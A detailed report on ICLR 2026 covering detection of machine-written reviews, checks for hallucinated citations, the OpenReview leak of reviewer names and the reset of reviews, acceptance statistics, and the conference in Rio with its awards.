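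It is easier to prove that a review is poor than that a language model wrote it. An area chair can open the paper and find an experiment that the review said was missing, but nothing in the paper shows who wrote the review. Reviewers can also answer complaints about quality more easily. A reviewer accused of inventing a reference can produce the publication, but one accused of using a chatbot can usually do little except deny it.

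A quality standard also covers careless people who write bad reviews without a language model. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, an essay on another conference's rules, supports this approach. It argues that the real problem is careless or hostile reviewers, who would have written destructive reviews anyway and can now write them faster, and that banning language models would slow down good reviewers without improving the worst ones. It recommends that conferences disqualify or demote reviewers who behave badly across several papers and years, whatever tools they use.

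A fluent machine-written review with no obvious falsehoods can pass this quality check. An area chair has to know the paper well to notice that the criticisms are generic or that the praise would fit any paper on the subject, and area chairs depend on the reviewers for that knowledge. The check is likely to work on the cruder cases that authors posted online in November, such as invented references or a list of 40 questions, but much less well on a competent imitation.

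Judging reviews one at a time can also miss overlap between those written by language models. Papers get three or four reviewers partly because different readers notice different things. Duarte and colleagues found that language models tend to make similar points about the same paper, while human reviewers make more varied ones, even after a model has polished their wording. Two machine-written reviews may therefore add little more than one, so an area chair could find each acceptable and still have less independent advice than the number of reviews suggests.

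ICLR's rules also let the chairs act on authorship without judging a review's quality. Reviewers had to state on the review form how they had used a language model, and those who didn't risked the desk rejection of their own papers. The organisers could have compared these statements with the detectors' results, but the retrospective doesn't mention any such comparison. If both detectors labelled a review as entirely AI-generated and the reviewer had declared no use of a language model, an area chair would have had good reason to ask for an explanation. The mismatch could not have justified an automatic penalty, because the label might have been a false positive.

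The chairs were right not to punish reviewers on the basis of two detectors, but they could have checked the disclosures with little effort. For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use a language model to submit their original assessment as well, so the organisers can compare it with the final text.

### Penalties and missing figures

ICLR described the consequences of poor reviewing differently in three documents:

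| Document | What the reviewer did | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer guide, before the reviews | Ignored a warning about a low-quality review, or failed to disclose the use of a language model | Possible desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
| Announcement, November 2025 | Posted a very poor review with false claims, misrepresentations or invented references | Consequences including desk rejection of the reviewer's own papers |
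| Retrospective, March 2026 | Repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews | Removal from the pool of reviewers in future |

The chairs note that they had also removed reviewers from the pool in earlier years, so the penalty was not a response to language models. It is a strange punishment for people who review only because the conference requires it. Someone who had a chatbot write four reviews to save time might be glad not to be invited again. It is unclear from the retrospective whether removal also prevents that person from serving as the registered reviewer for a paper, which would make the penalty harsher.

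The chairs do not define "repeatedly" either. Suppose it means at least two bad reviews, and a reviewer has a model write all four of theirs. If the two detectors jointly catch 81% of AI-generated reviews, there is a 98% chance that at least two of the four will appear on area chairs' lists. But if area chairs report only a quarter of the reviews on their lists, the chance of at least two reports falls to 18%. In this example, the outcome depends much more on how often area chairs report reviews than on how good the detectors are. The four papers under review may also be assigned to four different area chairs, each of whom sees only one of the reviews.

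The chairs may also have desk-rejected some reviewers' papers, as they had said they would. The retrospective gives a total of 779 desk rejections for procedural and content violations, without a full breakdown by reason. It mentions rejections for invented references in papers and for misconduct connected with the leak, but none for poor reviews. The chairs also describe an appeal channel for authors whose papers they had wrongly rejected over references, but none for reviewers whom area chairs had reported.

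In November, the chairs had promised another post about the desk-rejected papers and "irresponsible reviewers in a transparent manner". The leak came eight days later and gave them far more urgent work, which is a good explanation for missing the original timetable. By March they had finished selecting the papers, and the retrospective would have been a natural place for the figures. ICLR's posts do not give:

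- the number of reviews that both detectors flagged;
- how many of these the area chairs reported as poor, or discounted when they judged the papers;
- how many reviewers received a warning, lost a paper or left the pool;
- the names of the detectors, or their error rates on ICLR reviews.

The first two numbers would be most useful together. If area chairs had reported most of the flagged reviews, that would suggest that reviews written entirely by language models were usually bad. If they had reported very few, either the reviews were acceptable or the area chairs had no time to examine them. People who knew the papers could have helped distinguish between these explanations by closely reading a small sample of the flagged reviews.

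There is a reasonable case for keeping the detectors' names secret, because reviewers could otherwise test a generated review and revise it until it passed. Publishing the totals, however, would identify no one and would not help anyone avoid detection. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), published thirteen days before ICLR's retrospective, gives how many reviewers that conference penalised.

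In its later post on submission policies for 2027, ICLR describes reviewers who delegate their responsibilities to AI as a continuing challenge and promises a separate post on the subject, but gives no figures on penalties from 2026. Anyone can run new detectors on the public reviews, but only ICLR has the lists it sent to area chairs and the reports it received back.

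## How the organisers checked the papers

Authors at ICLR also used language models, though probably less heavily than reviewers. When Pangram scanned the reviews in November 2025, it also scanned about 19,000 submitted papers. Emi reports that 61% were mostly human-written, which *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* defines as having no more than 10% AI-generated text. Another 9%, or roughly 1,700 papers, had more than 50% AI-generated text. Pangram classified several hundred papers as fully AI-generated, and the organisers had already rejected and removed some others before Pangram downloaded the files.

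### What the paper scores mean

Pangram extracted the main text from each paper's PDF and removed the formatting, because language models tend to use certain kinds of formatting and the detector might have reacted to that alone. It then cut the text into segments and classified each one separately, without using EditLens. A paper's score is the percentage of its segments classed as AI-generated, so a paper with 5 flagged segments out of 20 would score 25%.

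According to NeurIPS, whose organisers used the same detector on some submissions in 2026, a score of 100% indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper. It does not mean that a model wrote every word. The scores for papers and reviews are therefore on different scales. A long paper also has to trigger the detector in every segment to score 100%, while a review may be only a few hundred words long. But several hundred papers out of 19,000 is at most about 5%, compared with 21% of reviews, and the different methods probably don't explain the whole gap.

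Emi puts the detector's false positive rate at 1 in 100,000 for scientific papers outside its training data, which would mean less than one false positive in the whole scan. As with the reviews, the rate applies only to papers people wrote without help.

Papers with more AI text received lower review scores. Emi suggests that their authors may have used AI to take shortcuts, or that research produced entirely by AI is still poor. Reviewers may also have recognised a chatbot's style and marked the paper down for it. Emi's averages are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The NeurIPS organisers say that the detector labelled only about 1% of the accepted ICLR 2026 papers as AI-generated, or around 54 of 5,355, which is consistent with the lower scores.

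Low scores kept most generated papers out of the conference, but people still had to review them. At four reviews each, even 300 such papers would have required about 1,200 reviews.

### Why the chairs wanted more than a score

In their announcement of 19 November, the program chairs said they would desk-reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it. They planned to run detectors on the papers and pass suspicious ones to area chairs. But ICLR would act only if an area chair or senior area chair found concrete evidence of a problem, such as a false claim or an invented reference. The retrospective of March 2026 confirms that the program chairs ran a detector on every submission and told area chairs which papers had a high proportion of AI text. It doesn't give the cut-off or the number of papers above it.

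The rules let authors use a model even to draft whole sections if they disclosed it, so a high detector score alone did not prove a violation. The chairs required concrete evidence to avoid relying on a detector, as they did with the reviews, but this made the disclosure rule hard to enforce. Authors who hid their use of a model and carefully corrected its mistakes were unlikely to be penalised.

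An invented reference is much easier to prove. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) points out that judging a paper's technical claims often takes an expert, while checking a reference only means finding out whether it leads to a real work by the named authors. The chairs also did not have to establish that a language model had invented the reference, because the August rules made authors responsible for false content however they had produced it.

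Reviewers sometimes caught these references. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs* describes a submission called BrainMIND, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Tsinghua University, that cited made-up titles and listed "Jane Doe" as an author in its references. A reviewer noticed and recommended a strong reject. The researchers corrected the list but withdrew the paper after more errors turned up. But few reviewers look up every reference in four papers, so the chairs turned to software.

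### Following one reference through the check

GPTZero is a Canadian company that sells AI-text detection and a citation checker. *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, by Esau, Shmatko and colleagues, gives an example of a hallucinated citation based on a real paper. The real paper, by Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Em Karniadakis, is about physics-informed neural networks and appeared in the *Journal of Computational Physics* in 2019. The hallucinated version keeps the journal, volume and page numbers, but changes the title to that of a survey of reinforcement learning and replaces the third author with George Costanza, a character from the sitcom *Seinfeld*.

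If a submission had cited this version, it would have gone through the following steps, as ICLR describes them:

1. Software extracts the reference from the submission.
2. It looks for the reference in several bibliographic databases and through an ordinary web search. No survey with that title and those authors turns up, so the software flags it.
3. An area chair looks at the flagged reference. The journal has a paper on those pages, but with a different title and a different third author.
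4. The program chairs check the reference again by hand. By the end, at least three people have reviewed the submission.
5. The program chairs desk-reject the submission.
6. The authors can appeal if they think the chairs made a mistake.

The human checks were necessary because the software had what the chairs call a significant false positive rate. For instance, it would flag a reference to a paper written in Chinese if the citing authors had translated the title into English, because the databases might list only the original title. An area chair would have to find the Chinese title to clear the reference. Esau and colleagues also give an example of a careless citation to the physics paper, with initials for first names, "froward" for "forward" and a broken link. They would not count it as hallucinated, because the title and authors still clearly match a real work.

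Even a very accurate checker will flag many innocent papers, because each paper gives it dozens of chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *p* of genuine references, and its errors are independent, then a paper with *n* genuine references has this chance of at least one false flag:

chance of a false flag = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a checker wrongly flags 1% of genuine references, a paper with 50 genuine references has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. With an error rate of 1 in 350, the chance is still 13%. Rejecting papers automatically would therefore have been indefensible, even at the lower error rate.

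The software costs little to run, but checking what it flags takes a lot of people's time. Russinovich and colleagues built a similar checker and spent about four cents per paper in one large scan. At that rate, checking all 19,525 ICLR submissions would cost less than $800. In GPTZero's own scan, described below, the software flagged 30% of papers. If the same share had been flagged at ICLR, the area chairs would have received nearly 5,900 papers, or three or four each, which is manageable. The few program chairs, who say that they checked all the flagged references themselves, would have had thousands of papers to check. ICLR has not published the number of flags, and it's unclear whether the area chairs first removed the obvious false alarms.

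The system was probably GPTZero's, although the retrospective doesn't name it. BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations* quotes Alex Cui, GPTZero's chief technology officer, as saying that the company was working with ICLR to check all 20,000 submissions before the acceptance deadline, then about a month away. *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) cites GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, as saying that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions.

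### GPTZero's 300 papers

GPTZero's results for ICLR came out in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. Esau and colleagues ran the company's checker on 300 submissions. It flagged 90, and people at GPTZero then confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 50 of them. Three to five reviewers had already assessed each of these 50 papers, and most had missed the fake references.

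Esau and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 300 papers, which they call only "a sample set". They could have picked them at random, or started with papers that already looked suspicious. The result therefore can't provide a rate for the whole conference, and the company had a commercial reason to publish a striking result. The individual cases are much better supported, because Esau and colleagues list all 50 papers with an example from each and a note on what is wrong with it, so anyone can look the references up.

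They warn that some of the papers had average scores of 8 out of 10 and would almost certainly have been published. BetaKit repeats this as if it applied to the papers in general. Sorting the 50 by the scores in GPTZero's list gives a different picture:

| Average review score | Papers |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 10 |
| 3 to 3.5 | 13 |
| Below 3 | 22 |

Only two papers had an average review score of 8. Nine in ten averaged below 5, and most of those would probably have failed review whether or not anyone checked the references.

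GPTZero found no matching work for about half of the 50 examples. Most of the others are distorted versions of real papers, including the examples from both papers that averaged 8. One has the right title but entirely the wrong authors. The other cites a well-known test of language models and gets the first three authors right, but adds seven people who did not work on it, some of whom don't exist. A few examples are less clear-cut. In one, the authors and conference are correct but the title is somewhat different and the year is wrong, a mistake that a person citing from memory could also make.

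Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, told BetaKit that a checker with the advertised 99% accuracy would falsely flag 200 of ICLR's 20,000 submissions. But Esau and colleagues use the 99% figure for the share of flawed citations that the tool catches, and they acknowledge that its false positive rate is higher. If people could not confirm the software's flags on 40 in every 300 papers, the total for ICLR would be about 2,600, thirteen times Attard-Frost's figure. People at GPTZero and ICLR checked the flags before acting on them, so most of these would have meant extra work for the checkers rather than an accusation against the authors.

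Two scans of NeurIPS 2025 papers show how much the result depends on what is counted. GPTZero ran the same tool on more than 4,000 accepted papers and found hallucinated references in at least 53, according to Goldman. The NeurIPS board put this at 1.1% of papers. Russinovich and colleagues, who excluded ordinary errors such as a wrong year or venue, found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty papers. GPTZero's staff confirmed every case by hand, which may account for some of the difference. Russinovich and colleagues also scanned accepted papers from ICLR, ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. They found that usually fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated, but some papers had five or more, and even award-winning papers contained likely cases.

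Tian told Goldman that about half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated references were probably AI-generated or used AI heavily. The other half presumably had less AI text, so a text detector alone might have missed them. A model can also write an entire paper with a perfect reference list, which a reference check would not flag. ICLR's two checks covered somewhat different papers, but the chairs would accept only the evidence from the reference check without further investigation.

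### Rejection for a single reference

ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, however good the rest of it was. The NeurIPS board was more lenient about the papers GPTZero had found at its own conference. It told Goldman that bad references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author might have given a model a partial description of a real source and asked it to format the entry. That could easily explain the two high-scoring ICLR papers, which both cited real works with the wrong authors.

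The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, favoured strict treatment. In its statement on desk-rejecting papers with invented citations, ACL argues that a citation asserts a relationship between two works, and that inventing one compromises the whole document. Jessica (2026) also attacks the NeurIPS board's position in a sarcastically titled blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research*.

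ACL's argument is strong when a cited work does not exist, because the authors cannot have read it and any claim that rests on it is unsupported. It is weaker when the work is real and relevant but its author list is garbled. ICLR's definition covered both cases, because it included "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information" as well as nonexistent documents. A fairer rule might have let authors correct errors in references to real papers, perhaps with a warning. But the chairs would then have had to decide in each case whether the authors had read the source, and it is reasonable to expect authors to check a bibliography before submission.

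### Near-duplicate papers

In November, the chairs also reported that some authors may have submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper without mentioning the others. Language models make this easier because they can reword a whole paper in minutes, but the chairs noted that some authors do it without them.

Authors have an incentive to submit several near-identical versions of a paper. ICLR accepted 27.4% of its 19,525 valid submissions. If each version had that chance independently, an author with two versions would have a 47% chance of getting at least one accepted, and an author with three would have 62%. Real decisions on near-identical papers would not be independent, so the gain would be smaller, but reviewers disagree enough for a second version to improve the odds. The conference has to find four more reviewers for each extra version.

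Double-blind review also makes the practice hard to notice. Two versions of a paper can go to different reviewers and area chairs, who cannot see that the authors are the same. The organisers can compare submissions by author, but they must still decide whether two papers with different wording make the same contribution. Software easily finds copied sentences, but someone may have to read both papers to spot a thorough paraphrase.

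The chairs said they were working out severe consequences and would explain them in a later post. The retrospective does not mention duplicates, so it is unclear how many the chairs confirmed or whether they punished anyone. For its 2026 conference, ICML required authors with several submissions on related topics to cite and discuss each one in the others, and to attach anonymous copies. ICML could reject all of an author's submissions for breaking this rule. The rule gives reviewers the information they need to spot a duplicate and makes concealing one a violation in itself.

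### What the 779 desk rejections include

The 779 desk rejections were 4% of all submissions. According to the retrospective, the rate was higher than in past years partly because of the reference check, and some of the rejections were for misconduct after the leak. Under the conference's rules, other papers may have been rejected because no author had registered as a reviewer, or because the authors had hidden instructions to language models in the text. ICLR has not published the number of rejections for any of these causes, including hallucinated references, or the number of successful appeals.

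Authors could also withdraw a paper before the chairs rejected it, as happened with BrainMIND. Authors withdrew 5,042 submissions in all, so the number of desk rejections would understate the problem even if ICLR gave a breakdown.

Still, these totals make it unlikely that GPTZero's rate held for the whole conference. One in six submissions would be about 3,250 papers. Even if all 779 desk rejections had been for hallucinated references, about 2,500 papers would remain. Either about half of all the withdrawn papers contained such references, or the chairs let a very large number through. Esau and colleagues themselves expected to find only hundreds of cases among the 20,000 submissions. More likely, their 300 papers were worse than average, or ICLR's chairs used a stricter standard for calling a reference hallucinated.

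## The leak of reviewers' names and the reset of the reviews

On 27 November 2025, eight days after the program chairs announced their checks on papers and reviews, ICLR learned that OpenReview was leaking names. A bug in the site's programming interface, through which other software fetches data, let outsiders look up the authors, reviewers and area chairs of papers under double-blind review. In early December, ICLR published a timeline, with times in US Eastern time:

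| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 10:09 am | ICLR hears of the bug and alerts OpenReview |
| 11:10 am | OpenReview fixes the bug |
| 12:09 pm | ICLR hears that a dataset with details of 10,000 submissions is circulating, and sends takedown requests |
| 4:30 pm | ICLR stops reviewers from editing their review forms |
| 28 November, 5:30 am | ICLR finds public comments on 600 papers that name the reviewers; OpenReview blocks the person posting them |
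| 10:00 am | ICLR emails everyone involved that it will restore the original reviews and replace the area chairs |
| 9:30 pm | OpenReview finishes restoring the reviews |
| 11:00 pm | ICLR finishes assigning new area chairs |

OpenReview fixed the bug in about an hour, but someone had already copied the data. By 1 December, every public copy that ICLR knew of was offline, though ICLR could not remove private copies.

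The chairs said the leak affected more than 10,000 papers, or 45% of the conference. That percentage doesn't match the official count of 19,525 submissions, of which 10,000 would be 51%. The chairs may have used a larger total that included submissions they later ruled invalid.

The chairs soon heard of possible collusion between authors and reviewers. They also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. In their March 2026 retrospective, they added that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. The chairs banned members of the ICLR community who had taken part and desk-rejected their papers. They also identified and banned the person who had spread the names.

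The leak let authors who had spent two weeks complaining about machine-written reviews find out who had submitted them. ICLR has not said whether this led to any of the harassment.

### Why the organisers reset every paper

Reviewers could normally have changed their scores until 2 December, so anyone who knew their names could gain by threatening or bribing them. Freezing the discussion removed that incentive. The leaked data also included the names of area chairs, who recommend the decisions, so the organisers gave every paper a new area chair whose name was not in the data.

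The two steps could not reverse any changes that reviewers had already made under pressure. The chairs had received reports that people might have known about the bug and exploited it since 11 November, when the discussion began. They could not tell which reviewers had changed their minds because of a good reply and which because of a threat, so they restored the text and scores of all reviews as they stood at the start of the discussion.

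Other conferences that used OpenReview took much smaller steps. ACL threatened anyone who used or shared the leaked names with desk rejection and multi-year bans, and NeurIPS, in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct*, promised its maximum penalties for harassment or retaliation. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service that ACL's conferences share, described its response in *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025). OpenReview's server logs showed that the leak had exposed the area chair or senior area chair of only nine of the service's papers. The organisers replaced those chairs and left the other papers as they were. They also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers whose earlier reviewers had been named in the leak.

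ACL Rolling Review had nearly finished its reviews when the leak happened, so there was little left to influence. ICLR was in the middle of its discussion period, and the circulating dataset covered about half of its papers. ICLR could have reset the reviews of only those papers, but someone might have looked up reviewers' names for other papers without publishing them. The chairs also decided within a day, probably before anyone had analysed the logs as thoroughly as OpenReview later did for ACL Rolling Review.

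The chairs considered starting again with new reviewers and area chairs, which they called the simplest option, but rejected it because it would have created an unreasonable amount of reviewing and disrupted other conferences. A second round would have required about 76,000 more reviews, and the first had taken a month, including the time spent chasing late reviewers. Starting again would also have discarded the machine-written reviews, but reviewers with an unexpected second batch to finish in December might have relied on language models even more.

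The new area chairs had to read the original reviews and the comments from authors and reviewers, then write the meta-reviews. ICLR put them in groups of three so they could consult each other on borderline papers, and offered to recruit emergency area chairs for anyone who needed a smaller load. It also moved the deadline for meta-reviews from 20 December to 6 January.

ICLR still hoped to announce decisions before 26 January, only a few days later than planned. The new schedule left less than three weeks between the meta-reviews and the announcement, down from nearly five. Much of the extra time for area chairs therefore came out of the time senior area chairs and program chairs had to compare decisions and discuss difficult cases.

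### What authors lost

ICLR gives authors an extra page for new results during the discussion. Some authors had spent two weeks running experiments that reviewers had asked for and had persuaded the reviewers to raise their scores, but the reset undid those increases.

Suppose four reviewers gave a paper scores of 4, 4, 6 and 6, and both reviewers who gave a 4 raised it to 6 after the authors replied. The average would have risen from 5 to 6, and the reset would have returned it to 5. The reset kept the comments, so if one of these reviewers had written that the new experiments resolved their concerns, the new area chair could take that into account. If the other had raised the score without commenting, the area chair would have no explanation to consider. A reviewer who had given in to a threat might also have left a friendly comment, which would have remained after the reset.

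*Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) models ICLR 2026 by accepting the papers with the highest average scores. In this model, changing one randomly chosen reviewer's score on each paper by one level, or two points, would flip the decision for about 30% of submissions. The true effect is probably smaller, because area chairs don't simply rank papers by average score.

According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to the use of AI in research, ICLR accepted 55.7–57.6% of the papers whose scores improved during the discussions of 2024 and 2025, compared with 7.8–12.4% of those whose scores stayed the same. Much of this gap may come from the quality of the papers themselves, because it is easier to answer reviewers' criticisms of a good paper.

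Original scores are a fairly good guide to final ones. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compared scores before and after the discussions of 2024 and 2025. According to the summary in *The Review Lottery* (2026), disagreement between reviewers fell by only 9–10%, mostly on high-quality papers, and the best predictors of a reviewer's final score were that reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores. The reset therefore probably changed little for most papers. It did the most harm to authors with borderline papers who had persuaded reviewers in their replies.

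The new area chairs had to infer how each discussion would have ended without the leak. This was especially hard when authors had promised further work, because an area chair who had not followed the exchange had to guess whether the reviewers would have accepted the promise. According to an audit of ICLR 2025 cited in *AI for Auto-Research*, authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during the discussion, and about a quarter of these were missing from the final versions.

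### Machine-written reviews after the reset

The discussion period is also the main chance to correct a bad review. Authors can point to the experiment that a reviewer claimed was missing, another reviewer can agree with them, and the first reviewer can then revise the text and the score. The freeze ended the discussion five days early. If a reviewer had already admitted to pasting in a model's answer and replaced it with a proper review, the reset restored the generated one.

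Pangram had labelled 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated. If those reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.79⁴). Each such review would make up a quarter of the paper's average score, and the reviewer could no longer answer questions about it on the review form.

An area chair new to the paper now had to decide how much such a review was worth. The previous area chair had helped to choose the reviewers and should already have known the reviews, while the new one had about a dozen unfamiliar papers to handle. But the new area chair had not already let the review through, and so might have been more willing to call it poor. Because area chairs had been told to infer the expected outcome, they could also discount a score that the authors had clearly refuted.

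The new area chairs could probably still read authors' private complaints about bad reviews, because authors on OpenReview address such messages to a submission's area chairs rather than to a named person. The detector results went out by email, so a new area chair would not have received results sent to the old one unless somebody forwarded them.

ICLR has not said when it sent those emails, so it is unclear whether the old or the new area chairs received them. The chairs' announced timetable had their checks ending between 26 November and 3 December, and the new area chairs took over in the middle of that period. The December post does not mention detector results among the new area chairs' tasks, but it describes those tasks in only a few sentences. If the emails went only to the old area chairs, the people who recommended the decisions may never have known which reviews both detectors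 had flagged.

### Whether the decisions came out as usual

In March, the chairs reported that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years. They took this as a sign that their approach had worked, but published no figures.

How much this shows depends on which scores the chairs compared. The restored scores of 2026 leave out any changes that reviewers made during the discussion, which the final scores include in an ordinary year. If the chairs compared the restored scores with the final scores of earlier years, a close match could mean that the new area chairs had mostly followed the original scores and given little weight to the authors' replies. That would be a sign of failure, because the area chairs were supposed to work out what the discussion would have changed.

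Comparing the original scores in every year would provide much better evidence. If the original scores predicted acceptance about as well in 2026 as before, the authors' replies probably influenced decisions to a similar degree. Kargaran and colleagues had both sets of scores for 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is possible.

A normal overall trend can still hide very uneven decisions. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) compares acceptance rates across research topics at ICLR from 2021 to 2026. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, the acceptance rate for a topic near the top of the range was 15 percentage points higher than for one near the bottom. Acceptance rates also differed between topics before the leak, so the reset may not have caused this gap. But an author could not learn from the overall trend whether their paper had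 an unusually strict area chair.

It would be hard to show that the reset caused any particular paper to be rejected, because peer review decisions already depend partly on chance. *The Review Lottery* describes two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, even without a leak.

The trend also can't show whether area chairs handled machine-written reviews properly. If they had followed the scores in those reviews as readily as any others, acceptance would still have tracked reviewers' opinions as usual.

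### More money for OpenReview

Many conferences depend on OpenReview, a nonprofit. Pineau, Precup and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Message from AI Research Leaders* that it had handled more than 278,000 submissions that year for over 1,300 conferences and workshops. They called it chronically underfunded, said it had less than a third of the staff of the preprint server arXiv, and pledged $1 million between them.

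Three days earlier, NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community's Infrastructure* (2025) had announced a $500,000 donation from the foundation behind that conference. The foundation cited the leak and wanted the money to pay for more staff, better security and stronger protection against manipulation.

ICLR announced that it was doubling its regular contribution, without giving the amount, and would regularly consider further increases. It published this after its account of the leak, but had made the commitment "earlier this year", so the decision may predate the leak.

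## The decisions and the conference in Rio

Despite the leak and the reset, ICLR completed its selection in time for the conference. It had received 19,525 valid submissions. The program chairs desk-rejected 779, and authors withdrew 5,042, according to ICLR's retrospective. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408.

### Two acceptance rates

ICLR reports an acceptance rate of 27.4%, which is the 5,355 accepted papers divided by all 19,525 submissions. The retrospective gives this rate right after the numbers of accepted and rejected papers, so a reader could easily mistake it for the acceptance rate among papers that received a decision, which was 38.9%.

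The 27.4% rate gives a better idea of how hard it was to get a paper into the conference, because many authors who withdraw have probably seen low scores and expect a rejection. The 38.9% is the acceptance rate for papers that stayed in review until the end.

Both were lower than in 2025. In the table below, the totals for 2025 come from ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), and the numbers of desk rejections and decisions come from Paper Copilot's *ICLR Statistics*, an unofficial count based on OpenReview. The counts differ slightly, but not enough to affect the comparison.

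| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 11,603 | 19,525 |
| Desk rejections | 148 | 779 |
| Papers decided | 8,615 | 13,763 |
| Papers accepted | 3,704 | 5,355 |
| Accepted, as a share of submissions | 31.9% | 27.4% |
| Accepted, as a share of decided papers | 43.0% | 38.9% |

The chairs desk-rejected 4.0% of submissions, up from 1.3%, partly because of the check for invented references. But desk rejections and withdrawals explain only about a third of the fall in the official acceptance rate. The rest came from area chairs and program chairs accepting a smaller share of the papers they judged. At the 2025 rate, they would have accepted about 560 more papers.

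The trading firm IMC, which sent researchers to Rio, concluded in *Reflections on ICLR 2026* (2026) that the conference had become notably more competitive. This could explain the lower acceptance rate, but the extra submissions may also have been weaker on average, which would fit Pangram's finding that papers with more AI text received lower scores. The acceptance rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

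### Five days at Riocentro

The conference took place from 23 to 27 April 2026 at Riocentro, a convention centre in Rio de Janeiro. The main conference filled the first three days and the workshops, which are smaller meetings on particular topics, filled the last two, according to *ICLR 2026* (2026), an account by the Brazilian research institute IIA-LNCC. It was the first ICLR held in South America.

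The Rio conference had 9,954 participants from 80 countries, 7,054 in person and 2,900 online. The 2025 conference in Singapore had 11,137 participants from 85 countries. IMC puts attendance in Singapore at 10,435 in person and 604 online, so in-person attendance fell by about a third, a much steeper fall than in total attendance. Over the same period the number of accepted papers rose by 45%, and the number of people on site per accepted paper fell from nearly three to 1.3.

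This mattered most for the poster sessions, where authors stand beside a printed summary of their work and answer questions. ICLR presented most of its accepted papers at these sessions, which it held only in person.

The location probably contributed more to the fall than the dispute over reviews did. ICML also had a dispute over machine-written reviews in 2026, yet its July conference in Seoul sold out for the first time, with 20,456 people registered to attend in person, according to ICML (2026). ICLR's attendance has also varied widely by location. It drew 3,758 participants in Kigali in 2023 and 6,533 in Vienna in 2024. Rio's in-person attendance was higher than the Vienna total.

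The largest groups of participants came from the United States (2,375) and China (1,804). Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview* lists more authors from China (11,395) than from the United States (5,251). Many authors evidently did not take part in the conference, even online.

### The programme

The programme included 224 talks on accepted papers, 40 workshops and six invited lectures, including Maja Matarić's on robots that assist people, Katie Bouman's on imaging black holes and Karen Adolph's on how infants learn to move. IMC's researchers noticed more work than in 2025 on reasoning, on agents that carry out tasks in many steps, and on where models fail. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) similarly concluded from the posters that large general-purpose models still dominated, but that researchers were now also asking how to evaluate, monitor and trust them.

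ICLR gave its Test of Time awards to two papers from 2016. One, by Alec Radford, Luke Metz and Soumith Chintala, introduced a design for neural networks that learn to generate images without labelled examples. The other, by Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues, presented a trial-and-error learning method for tasks such as driving a simulated car, where an action can take any value within a range.

A committee of twelve researchers chose the best new papers. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, explain the committee's choices and its procedure. It recognised three papers:

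- *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, an Outstanding Paper, concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Its authors prove that a transformer can describe some patterns in text far more compactly than older formal methods can. One consequence is that checking even simple properties of a transformer can require an impractical amount of computation.
- *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, also an Outstanding Paper, compares models that receive a complete instruction at once with models that receive it piece by piece. In more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models often guessed at missing details early on and then relied too heavily on those guesses.
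- *The Polar Express*, which received an Honorable Mention, improves a calculation inside Muon, a popular method for training neural networks. It uses only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips perform quickly.

The committee also mentioned weaknesses in all three papers. Its members knew of critiques of the first, discussed whether the models in the second were out of date, and thought some of the practical gains in the third were modest.

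### How the awards committee reviewed papers

The awards procedure was much more thorough than ordinary reviewing. The program chairs began with 36 candidates. Area chairs had nominated 20 of them, and 17 had very high review scores. Only one paper was in both groups. This small overlap suggests that area chairs and reviewers had rather different ideas of an exceptional paper, though some area chairs may have assumed that a paper with excellent scores needed no nomination.

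Each committee member read three papers and their reviews, then consulted the area chair, the senior area chair and one to three other researchers whose work was as close as possible to the paper's subject. Five members put forward one paper each and seven put forward none. The members without a conflict of interest then assessed all five finalists and voted. The process took five weeks.

ICLR could not review every submission this way. At three papers per person, the 13,763 decided papers would have required almost 4,600 committee members, nearly three times the number of area chairs. Each member would also have needed specialists to consult, and the conference already struggles to recruit those specialists as reviewers.

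Kamath and colleagues call the selection inherently subjective and say it may have missed excellent work even with this much attention. One member suggested hiding the authors' names from the committee, but the others thought this would be hard to enforce because ICLR had already announced the accepted papers.

### Discussion of reviewing in Rio

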